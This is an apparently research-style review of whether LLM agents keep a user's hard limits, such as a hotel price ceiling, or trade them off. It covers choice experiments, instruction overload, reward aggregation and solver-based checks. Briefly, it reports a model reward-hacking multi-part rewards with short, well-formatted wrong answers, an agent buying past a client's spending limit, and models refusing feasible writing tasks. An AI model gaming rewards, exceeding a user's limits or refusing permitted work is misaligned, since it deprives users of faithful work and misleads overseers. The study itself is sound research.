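A better test keeps the limit fixed and gradually improves an option that breaks it. Suppose the limit is $200 and the agent sees two hotels with the same guest rating. One costs exactly $200 and is 10 minutes from the venue. The other costs more and starts at the same distance, but the tester moves it closer one minute at a time. The tester then repeats the series with the second hotel at different prices.

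This table shows the longest walk at which each kind of agent would book the second hotel because it is closer:

| Agent | $201 | $205 | $210 | $220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the limit | never | never | never | never |
| Counts each extra dollar as 0.7 minutes of walking | 9 | 6 | 2 | never |
| Has forgotten the limit | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Has loosened the limit to $205 | 9 | 9 | never | never |

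An abrupt switch is compatible with a trade-off, because an agent using a perfectly consistent weighted sum switches as soon as the second hotel's score is higher. If the switching point moves with the price, the agent is making a trade-off. The agent in the second row requires a much shorter walk for a hotel $10 over the limit than for one $1 over.

Agents don't always make the same choice, so the tester should run each step many times. If an agent makes trade-offs with some randomness, the share of over-limit bookings will rise smoothly as the second hotel gets closer. If it forgets the limit in 30% of runs, the share will jump to about 30% as soon as the second hotel is any closer, then stay there. If it sometimes picks at random, it will occasionally book the second hotel even when that hotel is no closer.

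The tester should also try a version in which the traveller explains that their employer won't pay for any room over $200. If the over-limit bookings stop, the agent can follow a strict limit and had probably guessed that the original one was flexible. That guess would still be a mistake, but a different one from treating every limit as something to weigh against other preferences.

Most of the methods needed for this test already exist. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, such as chef's knives, in 140,000 trials. In one part, they raised the price of the premium version in small steps up to double. In another, they kept the prices fixed and gradually improved the premium version's description. Doubling the price ratio lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points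 on average, and doubling the ratio of quality scores raised it by 44.

The models responded to how much better or more expensive a product was, although the averages cover many products and would look gradual even if a model switched abruptly on each one. The prompts in these trials did not include a maximum price. Adding "spend at most $50" would test the collapse claim, but no one seems to have published such a test.

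### Trade-offs when nothing forbids them

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to the traveller's request. The researchers gave three models 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel and asked them to choose one from each pair for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, minibar, access to the hotel club, whether the guest could cancel, and whether the room came with a smartphone.

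The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit model, a standard way for economists to study choices. It gives each room a weighted sum U of its features, and the chance of choosing room A over room B is

P(A) = exp(U_A) ÷ (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B))

If the two scores are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Dividing the weight on a feature by the weight on price gives how much the model would pay for that feature.

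The formula fitted the choices well. On a scale where 0 means the features don't help to predict the choices and 1 means a perfect fit, it scored 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's choices implied values of about HK$849 for club access and HK$439 for free cancellation. With everything else equal, it would usually pay HK$800 more for club access but not HK$1,200 more. Its rule was compensatory, because adding free cancellation to the more expensive room would raise the features' combined value to HK$1,287, and Gemini would then usually pay the extra HK$1,200.

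The models made trade-offs, but the weight they gave each feature changed with how the prompt described it. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description of the club's breakfasts and cocktails, the amount each model would pay for access fell by almost half. A longer description of the harbour view, with beautiful boats and sunsets, nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for it and more than quadrupled what the other two would pay.

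In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) found similar results with more abstract choices. Models compared two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Drugs, for example, were rated on efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so the model always had to give something up.

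The researchers tested four small or medium-sized models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with more and less reasoning. They fitted a weighted sum to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on 100 new ones:

| Prediction rule | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 80.4% |
| Equal weights | 69.2% |
| Count the attributes on which each option is better | 63.4% |

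The fitted weights' accuracy of 80.4% is close to the most that could be expected, because the models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reordered a problem. Two runs agreed only 73% of the time. By a rough calculation, even knowing each model's usual answer to every problem would give an accuracy of at most about 84%.

The weights also allowed trade-offs that strict priority for effectiveness would rule out. When Qwen3-14B compared policies without extended reasoning, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, and compliance and safety had about 22% each. A policy that was one level less effective could therefore make up for it by being one level better on both compliance and safety.

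### Why asking the agent isn't enough

Freedman and Toni also asked the models to name the attribute that mattered most to each choice. The models named the attribute with the most influence in the fitted formula only 61% of the time. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes had almost equal influence. But even in the quarter of cases with the clearest leading attribute, the models named a different one 11% of the time.

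To find out whether the formula or the model's own explanation was the better guide, the researchers took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the formula picked out changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. So if an agent books B and says it chose the hotel for its excellent rating, a tester should change the rating and see whether the booking changes.

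Neither this experiment nor the one with hotel rooms gave the models strict rules. The hotel prompt asked the model to decide for the user, and the other prompts gave a broad goal, such as the best outcome for patients over five years. Weighing the options against each other is a sensible way to handle either request. A model that does so might still keep to a limit set by a user, just as a buyer who weighs price against quality for their own lunch can keep to a client's budget.

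### Preferences that turn into rules

Some evidence points the other way. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, a system that changes web pages before an agent sees them. The researchers used it to test 17 models in over 80,000 trials on a shopping site. In each trial, the agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. The researchers varied the prices and ratings and sometimes added text such as "This product is a best seller!"

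Higher ratings had a strong effect on most models. Lower prices also mattered, and for many models they mattered much more when the ratings were equal. The table gives the increase in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points:

| Model | Higher rating | Lower price, ratings may differ | Lower price, ratings equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
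| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 |

Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a simple ordered rule, in which the agent compares ratings first and uses price when the ratings don't settle the choice. That would be a lexicographic order, the opposite of collapse. But a weighted sum could produce the same pattern. If two products have the same rating, price is the main difference left, so an agent following either rule should usually choose the cheaper one.

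They also found that the size of a difference mattered much less than its direction. Once one product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little effect. This is weak evidence against a weighted sum, because the products in this part of the study had roughly equal ratings. An agent that calculated a weighted sum exactly would choose the cheaper of two otherwise equal products whether it saved $1 or $20. To tell the rules apart, a tester would need to make the better-rated product steadily more expensive. An agent using a weighted sum would eventually switch to the cheaper product, while an agent that strictly puts ratings first would keep choosing the better-rated one.

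The results for users with stated preferences are more convincing. The researchers gave six of the models a short description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or a note that the user highly values expert recommendations. The preference then dominated the choice, and in a 2026 summary of the study, the researchers write that preferences like a tight budget "act almost like hard rules". With the note about experts, the agents almost always bought the product with the added recommendation, and price and rating mostly stopped mattering.

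That can also be a mistake, because someone on a tight budget might happily pay $1 more for a product with much better reviews, and nothing in the description rules this out. These agents seem to have turned a soft preference into something close to strict priority. Other agents have made the same kind of mistake in other tasks, such as treating "around $200" as an upper limit or a general liking for do-it-yourself work as a rule. So agents can treat a request as more strict than the user meant, as well as less strict, and the collapse claim explains only the second error.

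The hotel experiment had a similar result. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95% of the time. The researchers consider this unrealistic, since even a student might pay slightly more for a room they can cancel. But the description is close to a request for the lowest price, so I would count Gemini's choices as faithful, or nearly so.

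With no information about the user, Gemini's choices fitted a weighted sum better than those of any other model in the study. When given one sentence about the user, Gemini followed a strict rule instead. How a model chooses without instructions is therefore weak evidence of how it will choose with them, which is a problem for the argument that infers collapse from trade-offs.

### Too many requirements at once

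If agents can follow strict rules, many of their violations must have a cause other than inability. An agent may search poorly, or it may tend to follow the later of two conflicting requirements. A tester can check for poor search by putting all six hotels in the prompt, and for the effect of order by moving the price limit to the end of the request. An agent that lets a hotel's other merits outweigh the price limit should still book B in both cases.

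The agent may also have been overloaded with instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to 12 requirements, all of which a program could check. One task asks for an essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, avoids the letter "e", uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

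The models succeeded 71% of the time when given one requirement. When given eight, they met 41% of the individual requirements but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, and its success rate fell below 50% at seven requirements. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below 50% at three or fewer.

Vasileva concludes that the failures are nearly independent and simply add up. Within each model, missing one requirement was only weakly linked to missing another, with an average correlation of 0.07. (Multiplying the overall averages would again be too pessimistic, probably because they mix strong models with weak ones and easy requirements with hard ones.)

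The correlations are also evidence against trade-offs. If models gave up one requirement to do better on another, success on the two would be negatively correlated. Only one of the 601 pairs of requirements had a negative correlation, and it was tiny. This is only moderate evidence, because many of the requirements don't compete with each other.

When requirements conflicted, all 15 models tended to drop the same ones. For example, a text can't both include the word "telephone" and avoid the letter "e". In conflicts like this, the models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. This could reflect a built-in order of priorities, or the models may just have kept whichever requirement was easier to meet.

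Some failures had causes other than the difficulty of meeting several requirements at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on feasible tasks were refusals. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when it was allowed a longer output. Asking models to plan before writing didn't consistently help. When three models were allowed to check and revise their work, two of them could handle at most one more requirement.

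The traveller could test for overload in the hotel request by also asking for wifi, towels, a lift and a private bathroom, which all six hotels have. If the agent uses a weighted sum, these add the same amount to every hotel's score, so the ranking stays the same. If the agent starts booking B more often, overload is the better explanation. The original request has only a few parts, so it probably wouldn't overload a strong model. But a deployed agent also has to follow its operator's instructions, which contained about 12 constraints on average in AGENTIF.

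### Reasoning that distracts from the request

Thinking through a task before answering can also make a model lose track of the user's instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on two benchmarks, ComplexBench and IFEval. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple rules, such as a minimum number of words. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models on IFEval and all 14 on ComplexBench.

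The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3 8B's IFEval score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them dropped only slightly, so this may be a minor problem for current agents. In the stock-buying tasks described earlier, the models that reason before answering were best at meeting the conditions.

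The researchers read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning often helped with formatting and with unusual rules about words, such as using the letter "q" six times. When it hurt, the model had usually focused on the content and failed to follow a simple rule, or added something helpful that broke one. One typical mistake was adding an English explanation to an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

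They also measured how much attention the models gave to the words that stated the constraints. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. Attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning, and in the model they analysed in detail, it fell further when reasoning made the answer worse. This fits the idea that reasoning distracts the model, but it doesn't prove that lower attention caused the mistakes.

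If the cause is distraction, repeating "at most $200 a night" after the reasoning and just before the booking should reduce over-limit bookings, however good the over-limit hotel is. If the cause is collapse, there is no reason to expect this reduction, because the hotels and the user's wishes haven't changed. But a reminder might make an agent give the limit more weight, so the tester should combine it with the step-by-step test. If the agent still books the over-limit hotel once it is close enough, the agent is probably making a trade-off.

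### Constraints a model represents but doesn't use

A model may also have the information it needs and not use it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied this in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, using questions with an unstated constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect whether the constraint applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

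But the strength of the signal correlated only weakly with the model's decision (0.13 and 0.22). The researchers conclude that the models represent the constraint but often fail to use it. The probe alone can't establish this, because it might be detecting differences in wording between the two versions of a question instead of the constraint.

They therefore ran a second experiment using activation patching. They gave the model a version of the question that stated the constraint, copied part of its internal activity, and inserted it into a run where the constraint was unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this made the odds of the right answer over the tempting one about 590 times higher on average, and it had little effect on questions where the constraint didn't apply. So the information can change that model's decision. The patch did almost nothing in GPT-OSS-20B, where the information seems to be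 present but to have little influence, at least at the point where the researchers inserted it.

This study tests constraints that the model has to infer, whereas a price ceiling is much more explicit. All 14 models in the wider experiment did better when the question stated the constraint, with accuracy ranging from 86% to 97%. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead lowered every model's accuracy, by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 and 10 for GPT-5.4. An irrelevant sentence wouldn't change a weighted sum of the options' merits, so this result fits distraction better than collapse.

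Seven models tended to apply constraints that weren't there, two tended to miss constraints that were, and five made both mistakes about equally often. Turning on extended reasoning made four of the models much more likely to apply an absent constraint. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy was three percentage points higher when the constraint applied than when it didn't, and with reasoning this gap grew to 57 points. In the writing tasks, by contrast, reasoning made models fail to follow rules that the user had stated.

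For the hotel request, a tester could ask the agent to mark each hotel as within or over the limit before it books. If the agent marks B as over the limit and books it anyway, it hasn't misread the price or forgotten the limit. It may be trading the limit for a shorter walk, or it may have failed to use its own note when booking. Gradually increasing B's walking time would help to separate these explanations. An agent that is making a trade-off should stop booking B well before the other hotels are as close, because a small saving in walking time no longer justifies the extra $5. If the agent isn't using its note, it should keep booking B for as long as B is the closest hotel.

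## Single scores in training and evaluation

If agents do trade away limits that users meant strictly, their training may be partly responsible. Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to follow instructions. A checker tests each answer against the constraints, and a formula combines the results into one number, the reward. As in the training on must-haves, answers with above-average rewards become more likely, so the formula determines which mistakes the model learns to avoid.

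### Nine constraints out of ten

A common way to get a single score is to average the scores for each constraint. *Instructions are all you need* (2025), for example, uses code to score the constraints that code can check as 0 or 1, and a trained model to estimate the probability that the answer meets each of the others. The reward is the mean of these scores. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the answer meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

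Suppose the traveller's request has ten constraints: the price ceiling and nine small rules about how to write the confirmation.

| Answer | Average reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all ten | 1.0 | 1 |
| Breaks only the price ceiling | 0.9 | 0 |
| Breaks one writing rule | 0.9 | 0 |
| Breaks two writing rules | 0.8 | 0 |

An average score penalizes booking a room that's too expensive no more than one writing mistake and less than two. With an all-or-nothing reward, following the other instructions can't make up for exceeding the price ceiling, but all three failures are treated alike. Neither formula reflects that the ceiling matters most.

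The all-or-nothing reward is also sparse, meaning the model rarely earns it. If a model meets all ten constraints 1% of the time and writes six answers to each request, all six will fail for about 94% of requests. They all get zero, so comparing them provides no training signal.

*Replay Failures as Successes* describes a way to avoid this problem while keeping the all-or-nothing reward. The model writes six answers, and the method selects two that failed. For each, it removes the missed constraints from the request, then rewards the answer as a success on the shortened request. Early in training, the selection favours answers the model was unsure about, and later those that met more constraints.

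For the early landing, hotel B fails because its $205 price is over the ceiling. If the method deletes the ceiling, B becomes the right answer because it's the closest hotel. The model therefore sees the same booking fail with the ceiling and succeed without it, which seems a good way to teach what a ceiling does. But the method checks only constraints, so booking C would count as a success even though D is much closer.

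The researchers trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint. Replaying failures produced higher scores than either ordinary reward, all-or-nothing or average, in all 21 comparisons. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.6% before training, 76.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, 77.3% with the average reward and 81.0% with replay.

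The averaged reward beat the all-or-nothing reward in 17 of the 21 comparisons, usually by about a point. So a reward that allows trade-offs doesn't necessarily make a model worse at meeting every constraint, probably because it gives the model more to learn from.

### When the sum rewards the wrong answers

Adding rewards together with fixed weights can still score a wrong answer above a correct one. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a short response. A short wrong answer in the right format earned two points, while a long correct answer in the wrong format earned one.

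| Training | Correct answers | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Weights that change during training | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

According to Yuan and colleagues, the model improved on format and length first because they are easier to learn. Once most of its answers were short and wrong, it had few correct ones to learn from. Their remedy in the last row gives more weight to any criterion that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. But equal weights don't always cause this problem, and with another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, they raised the share of correct answers from 8.5% to 15.9%.

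A developer can instead build a strict priority into the reward. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) starts from a training method that rescales each reward to the same spread within a group of answers and then adds the rewards up. Suppose eight maths answers are all correct, and one has a length score 0.01 below the others. Rescaling magnifies this difference, and the longer answer gets −2.47. In a group with four correct answers of acceptable length and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87, so the method can penalise an answer more for being slightly too long than for being wrong.

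CONCUR makes the smallest changes to the secondary rewards that ensure they never favour an answer with a lower main reward. By default, it also ignores secondary differences between answers with a perfect main reward. This is stricter than the traveller's request, where ratings still break ties. In tests with three models on maths, code, instruction following and writing, CONCUR scored higher on average than seven other methods. It also did better than dropping the secondary rewards altogether, which raised one model's maths score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3.

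Calling a reward lexicographic doesn't guarantee that it enforces a priority. The lexicographic reward in *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system for generating research ideas, has five primary and four secondary criteria. It counts only the primary criteria if an idea meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria therefore gets 7 points, more than the 5 points for an idea that meets all five primary criteria.

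*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) uses a reward that follows the priority order. It ranks correct answers above wrong ones, then sorts the correct ones into bands by length, and uses a quality score only to rank answers within a band. Fixed bands can treat answers of similar length as tied without creating cycles in the ranking, although two answers of almost the same length can fall into different bands.

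### Rewards for conditional rules

Averaging also causes a problem when some rules don't apply. *LsrIF* leaves those rules out of the reward, and it reduces the credit for later steps when an earlier one fails. A 7B model trained this way rose from 61.7% to 71.5% on IFEval. It reached 67.6% when trained with a plain average, so the structured reward accounts for about four of the ten points gained.

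*When Instructions Change* (2026) goes further and penalises answers that still follow an instruction the user has withdrawn. Similar penalties could discourage models from applying rules whose conditions are false, but they would need careful design. For the early landing, E is the wrong choice because D is closer, not because E has a night desk. If D also had a night desk, it would still be the right choice, but a simple penalty for booking a hotel with one would punish the model for choosing it.

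### Preferences that need more than one number

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows when no single reward can express a priority for choices that involve risk. It starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that if a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, the person chooses as if maximising the expected value of one number. Three of the conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles, that the preferences are never circular, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which one the person prefers.

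Strict priorities break only the fourth condition, continuity. Suppose the traveller prefers D to E, and E to arriving at a locked hotel. Continuity requires that, at some probability of a locked door, the traveller finds D with that risk exactly as good as E without it. If the traveller won't accept any risk of a locked door for a shorter walk, no such probability exists, because D is better than E at zero risk and worse at any risk above zero.

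Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition "Safety First" and prove that, with the other conditions in place, it requires an ordered pair of numbers:

(−chance of the unsafe outcome, expected utility if safe)

The person compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal, so even a one-in-a-million difference in risk outweighs any difference in comfort. The researchers extend this rule to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, but acknowledge that objectives like this may be uncommon in practice.

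A constrained decision process instead maximises one expected value while keeping others within limits. Suppose a safe plan is worth 5, a plan with a 2% risk is worth 9, and the limit on risk is 1%. The best policy is to choose between them by a coin toss, which gives a risk of 1% and an average value of 7. An agent that uses an ordered pair, comparing risk first and then value, always takes the safe plan. The best policy in a constrained process can also depend on where the agent starts, whereas a lexicographic process with standard discounting always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point.

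A limit on an average doesn't fit the traveller's ceiling, because a coin toss between a $150 room and a $250 room costs $200 on average. Putting price first in a lexicographic order doesn't fit either, since it would lead to C. The request needs an ordered list that starts with a yes-or-no check:

(meets every hard constraint, −minutes, rating)

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar conclusion about shutdown instructions in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. Adding separate scores for the task and the shutdown fails, as it did for the rental car, because whether the user wants the agent to shut down depends on what the user has told it. The paper instead gives the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task.

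They also identify a problem with the data that developers use to train reward models. Annotators usually have to choose one of two answers, even if they consider the answers incomparable. If they choose at random, they may later reverse their choice, which looks like a mistake.

### A single reward doesn't prove a single-score decision

None of this shows that a model trained on a single score also uses one to make decisions. Training uses the reward to grade answers, but the model doesn't have to calculate it when it books a hotel. A model that rejects every hotel over the limit and then compares walking times would earn full reward under many formulas, including the average. The all-or-nothing reward is also a single number, and a model can earn it every time only by meeting every constraint. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known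 and fixed.

A model trained on a strict priority might still make trade-offs when its options are unfamiliar. To find out how much the reward matters, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with an averaged reward and one with a strict priority. They could then show both copies a hotel that exceeds the user's limit and gradually move it closer to the venue. If only the copy trained with the averaged reward starts booking it, the reward is probably the cause.

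### Keeping limits without retraining

Developers can also apply thresholds while a model writes its answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximises one reward while keeping the others above set levels. The paper calls this satisficing, but SITAlign is closer to the epsilon-constraint method because it doesn't stop at the first acceptable answer.

For each new token, SITAlign takes ten likely candidates and estimates how each would affect the final rewards. It then chooses using a weighted sum, but recalculates the weights at every step to meet the thresholds. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted combination of rewards, and it still met the threshold for harmlessness.

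The weighted method was more harmless than the threshold required, so other weights might have made it more helpful. A fairer comparison would adjust the weights until both methods were equally harmless. SITAlign's thresholds apply to the expected reward, so a single answer can still fall below them.

*CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) changes the agent's system prompt instead. It searches for the prompt that lets the agent complete the most tasks while keeping requests for a human agent, extra tool calls and prompt length within limits. A language model rewrites promising prompts, and each limit has a weight that rises when the best prompts break it and falls when they stay well within it.

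They tested CAPO with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 on the airline, shop and phone-company tasks from the τ-bench family. It met every limit in all six settings. The original prompt and two methods with fixed, equal weights each did so in only one, and a method that looked for good trade-offs without using the limits never did. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on the airline tasks:

| Prompt | Tasks completed | Requests for a human | Extra tool calls |
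|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | none | 80% | 80% |
| Original | 55% | 95% | 92% |
| GEPA (fixed weights) | 65% | 30% | 152% |
| CAPO | 45% | 55% | 77% |

GEPA completed more tasks and asked for a human less often, but it far exceeded the limit on tool calls. CAPO kept to the limits but completed fewer airline tasks than the original prompt. Completion didn't fall in any of the other five settings. The airline scores come in steps of five points, which suggests there were only about 20 tasks, so CAPO may have completed just two fewer than the original prompt.

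Fixed penalties also caused problems when the researchers trained the agent itself. With Qwen3-8B, the mild and strict sets of penalties each kept the agent within every limit in at most one of the three areas. With the larger Qwen3-32B, both sets kept it within every limit in all three areas, but the strict set cut task completion from 15–45% to 0–12.5%.

CAPO's limits apply to averages over many tasks. They suit a company that wants to control its overall costs, but an agent could keep its average hotel price under $200 and still exceed one traveller's limit. Dong and colleagues also say that prompt optimisation doesn't replace hard safeguards for high-stakes actions.

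### What an average score hides

Averages are a problem in testing too. Of the three versions of Qwen3-4B in the maths table, the least accurate has the highest average. The shopping agent that chose the lower-quality product still scored 0.714 out of 1.

ComplexIF, the November 2026 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by also reporting how often a model meets every constraint. On the tasks that code can check, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 48.4%, and the average across 14 models was 25.1%. The researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so impossible requests don't explain the low scores.

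In ComplexIF's conversations of four to ten user turns, models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last, so they didn't seem to forget early ones. But every constraint stays in force until the end and counts equally, so the results don't measure how well models follow priorities or conditions.

For requirements such as tone, the score also depends on which model judges the answers. When Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B graded the same answers, a model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge. Claude gave 12 of the 14 models their highest score, and GPT-5.5 gave 13 of them their lowest. The ranking of the models barely changed, so comparisons under one judge are fairly safe, but a five-point difference between papers that use different judges could come from the judges alone.

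Any two judges agreed on 94–96% of individual items. Tasks averaged 6.8 items each, so if disagreements were independent, two judges would disagree about at least one item in roughly 30% of tasks. Xu and colleagues recommend checking format rules with code, which could check the limits in the hotel request just as easily.

### A report that shows the structure

A better report would keep apart the mistakes that a single score combines. It would give the rate of violations at each level of priority, for example for the operator's rules, the user's hard limits and the user's ranked preferences. For conditional rules, it would count two errors separately:

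- **Missed trigger:** the condition holds, but the agent breaks the rule.
- **False trigger:** the condition doesn't hold, but adding the rule to the request changes the agent's choice.

The comparison with and without the rule is needed because an agent may book a hotel with a night desk for some other reason. Finally, the report would show how often the agent chose the best booking among those that meet every hard constraint.

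The table applies this to five agents that each book a hotel for the early landing and then for the late one.

| Agent and bookings | Constraints met | Ceiling broken | Missed trigger | False trigger | Best feasible hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (D, E) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Always applies the desk rule (E, E) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
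| Minimises price (C, C) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Never applies the desk rule (D, D) | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Ignores the ceiling (B, B) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | no feasible booking |

The first three agents all meet 100% of the constraints and differ only in the last two columns. When an agent doesn't book the best hotel, the report should also name the most important criterion on which its choice was worse. For the early landing, booking A is worse only on the tie-break, while booking C adds seven minutes to the walk.

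A leaderboard could produce a single ranking without averaging all its measures together. For example, it could admit only agents that break hard limits in fewer than 1% of requests, and rank those by how often they choose the best feasible option. The test would need to be fairly large, because an agent that breaks no limits in 300 requests could still have a true violation rate of about 1%.

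## Solvers, code and checks that carry the constraints

Better training can make an agent more likely to respect a limit, but a developer can also take that job away from the model. The model translates the request into explicit constraints, and an ordinary program applies them. For the hotel request, the program needs only a few lines:

```
options = hotels with price <= 200
if landing_time > 22:00:
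    keep only the options with a 24-hour desk
sort options by minutes (lowest first), then rating (highest first)
if no options remain: ask which requirement to change
otherwise: book the first option
```

The program first filters by price and, when the condition applies, by night desk. It then sorts by walking time and uses ratings only to break ties. For the early landing, it removes B and sorts the rest into D, A, E, F, C. For the late landing, only C, E and F pass both filters, and it sorts them into E, F, C. It therefore books D for the early landing and E for the late one, which are the faithful answers.

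B's short walk can't make up for its price, because the program removes B before it compares any walking times. The program also won't lose track of the limit in a long conversation or get the arithmetic wrong, as GPT-5.4 did when it bought past its client's 15% limit. But the model still has to find the hotels and write the program. (Code can help with the search too, as it did in COMPASS.)

### Searching every combination

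A program is especially useful when a limit covers several purchases together. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that websites should offer agents typed actions, which are functions with named inputs and structured outputs. A Google Maps function, for example, would take two places and return the distance and travel time, so the agent wouldn't have to click through a page made for people.

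In one example, a user needs seven kinds of furniture, including a bed frame, a mattress and a desk. The agent has to find three candidates for each and choose the combination with the highest overall rating that costs at most $1,000 in total. With typed actions, the agent collected the prices and ratings and wrote a loop that checks all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, which a computer can do almost instantly.

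An agent that worked by clicking chose items one at a time until it went over budget, then stopped with some of the furniture missing. This greedy approach can fail even when a full set is affordable. With $100 for a desk and a chair, an agent that first picks the best desk, at $70, can't afford a $45 chair, although a $50 desk would have left enough.

The clicking agent also made a mistake when ranking hotels by their total distance to several museums. It measured one route through all the museums instead of adding up each hotel's distances to them, so the result looked plausible but was based on the wrong distance.

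Both examples come from a paper that argues for typed actions, so they don't show how often clicking agents fail. The advantage may also come mostly from the code. A clicking agent that noted the prices and then ran the same loop would presumably choose the same furniture.

Code can loosen a limit too. The loop published by Jiang and colleagues stores the total cost as a whole number. If the function that adds up the prices drops the cents, a basket costing $1,000.80 will pass a $1,000 limit.

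### Letting users mark rules as hard or soft

The hotel program relies on the model to identify which wishes are strict. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that decision to the user. In an earlier version of the planning system, users set the strictness of each rule with a slider but found it hard to tell what the numbers meant. Users now label each rule "hard" or "soft".

The system handles a hard rule in four steps:

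1. A small language model translates the rule into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".
2. The system translates the formula back into ordinary language, and the user accepts it or deletes it and tries again.
3. GPT-4 writes three plans and converts each one into a formal list of steps.
4. A model checker, which is a program that examines every state a plan can reach, reports the hard rules that the plan breaks.

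For soft rules, a language model gives each plan one to five stars and explains its rating.

The system then lists the plans with the fewest broken hard rules first. It doesn't reject any plans, so the user can still end up with one that breaks a hard rule. Counting violations also treats all hard rules as equally important, so a plan that ignores a child's allergy would rank above one that breaks two scheduling rules.

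Twelve people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party using versions of the system with both kinds of rule, only one kind, or neither. They rated the full system as more useful and satisfying than the version with neither, and they had to make fewer corrections with it. Their ratings of the full system and the version with only soft rules didn't differ significantly, though a study of 12 people could easily have missed a real difference.

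Participants were much less forgiving of mistakes with hard rules. Six were frustrated because the system had misread a rule or missed a violation, and one called a single missed rule "a deal breaker". Each run of the model checker took about three minutes, which discouraged people from revising their hard rules.

### When the translation causes the collapse

A program applies a weighted sum as reliably as a filter. If the model turns a limit into a weight, it has already reduced the request to a single objective before the program runs.

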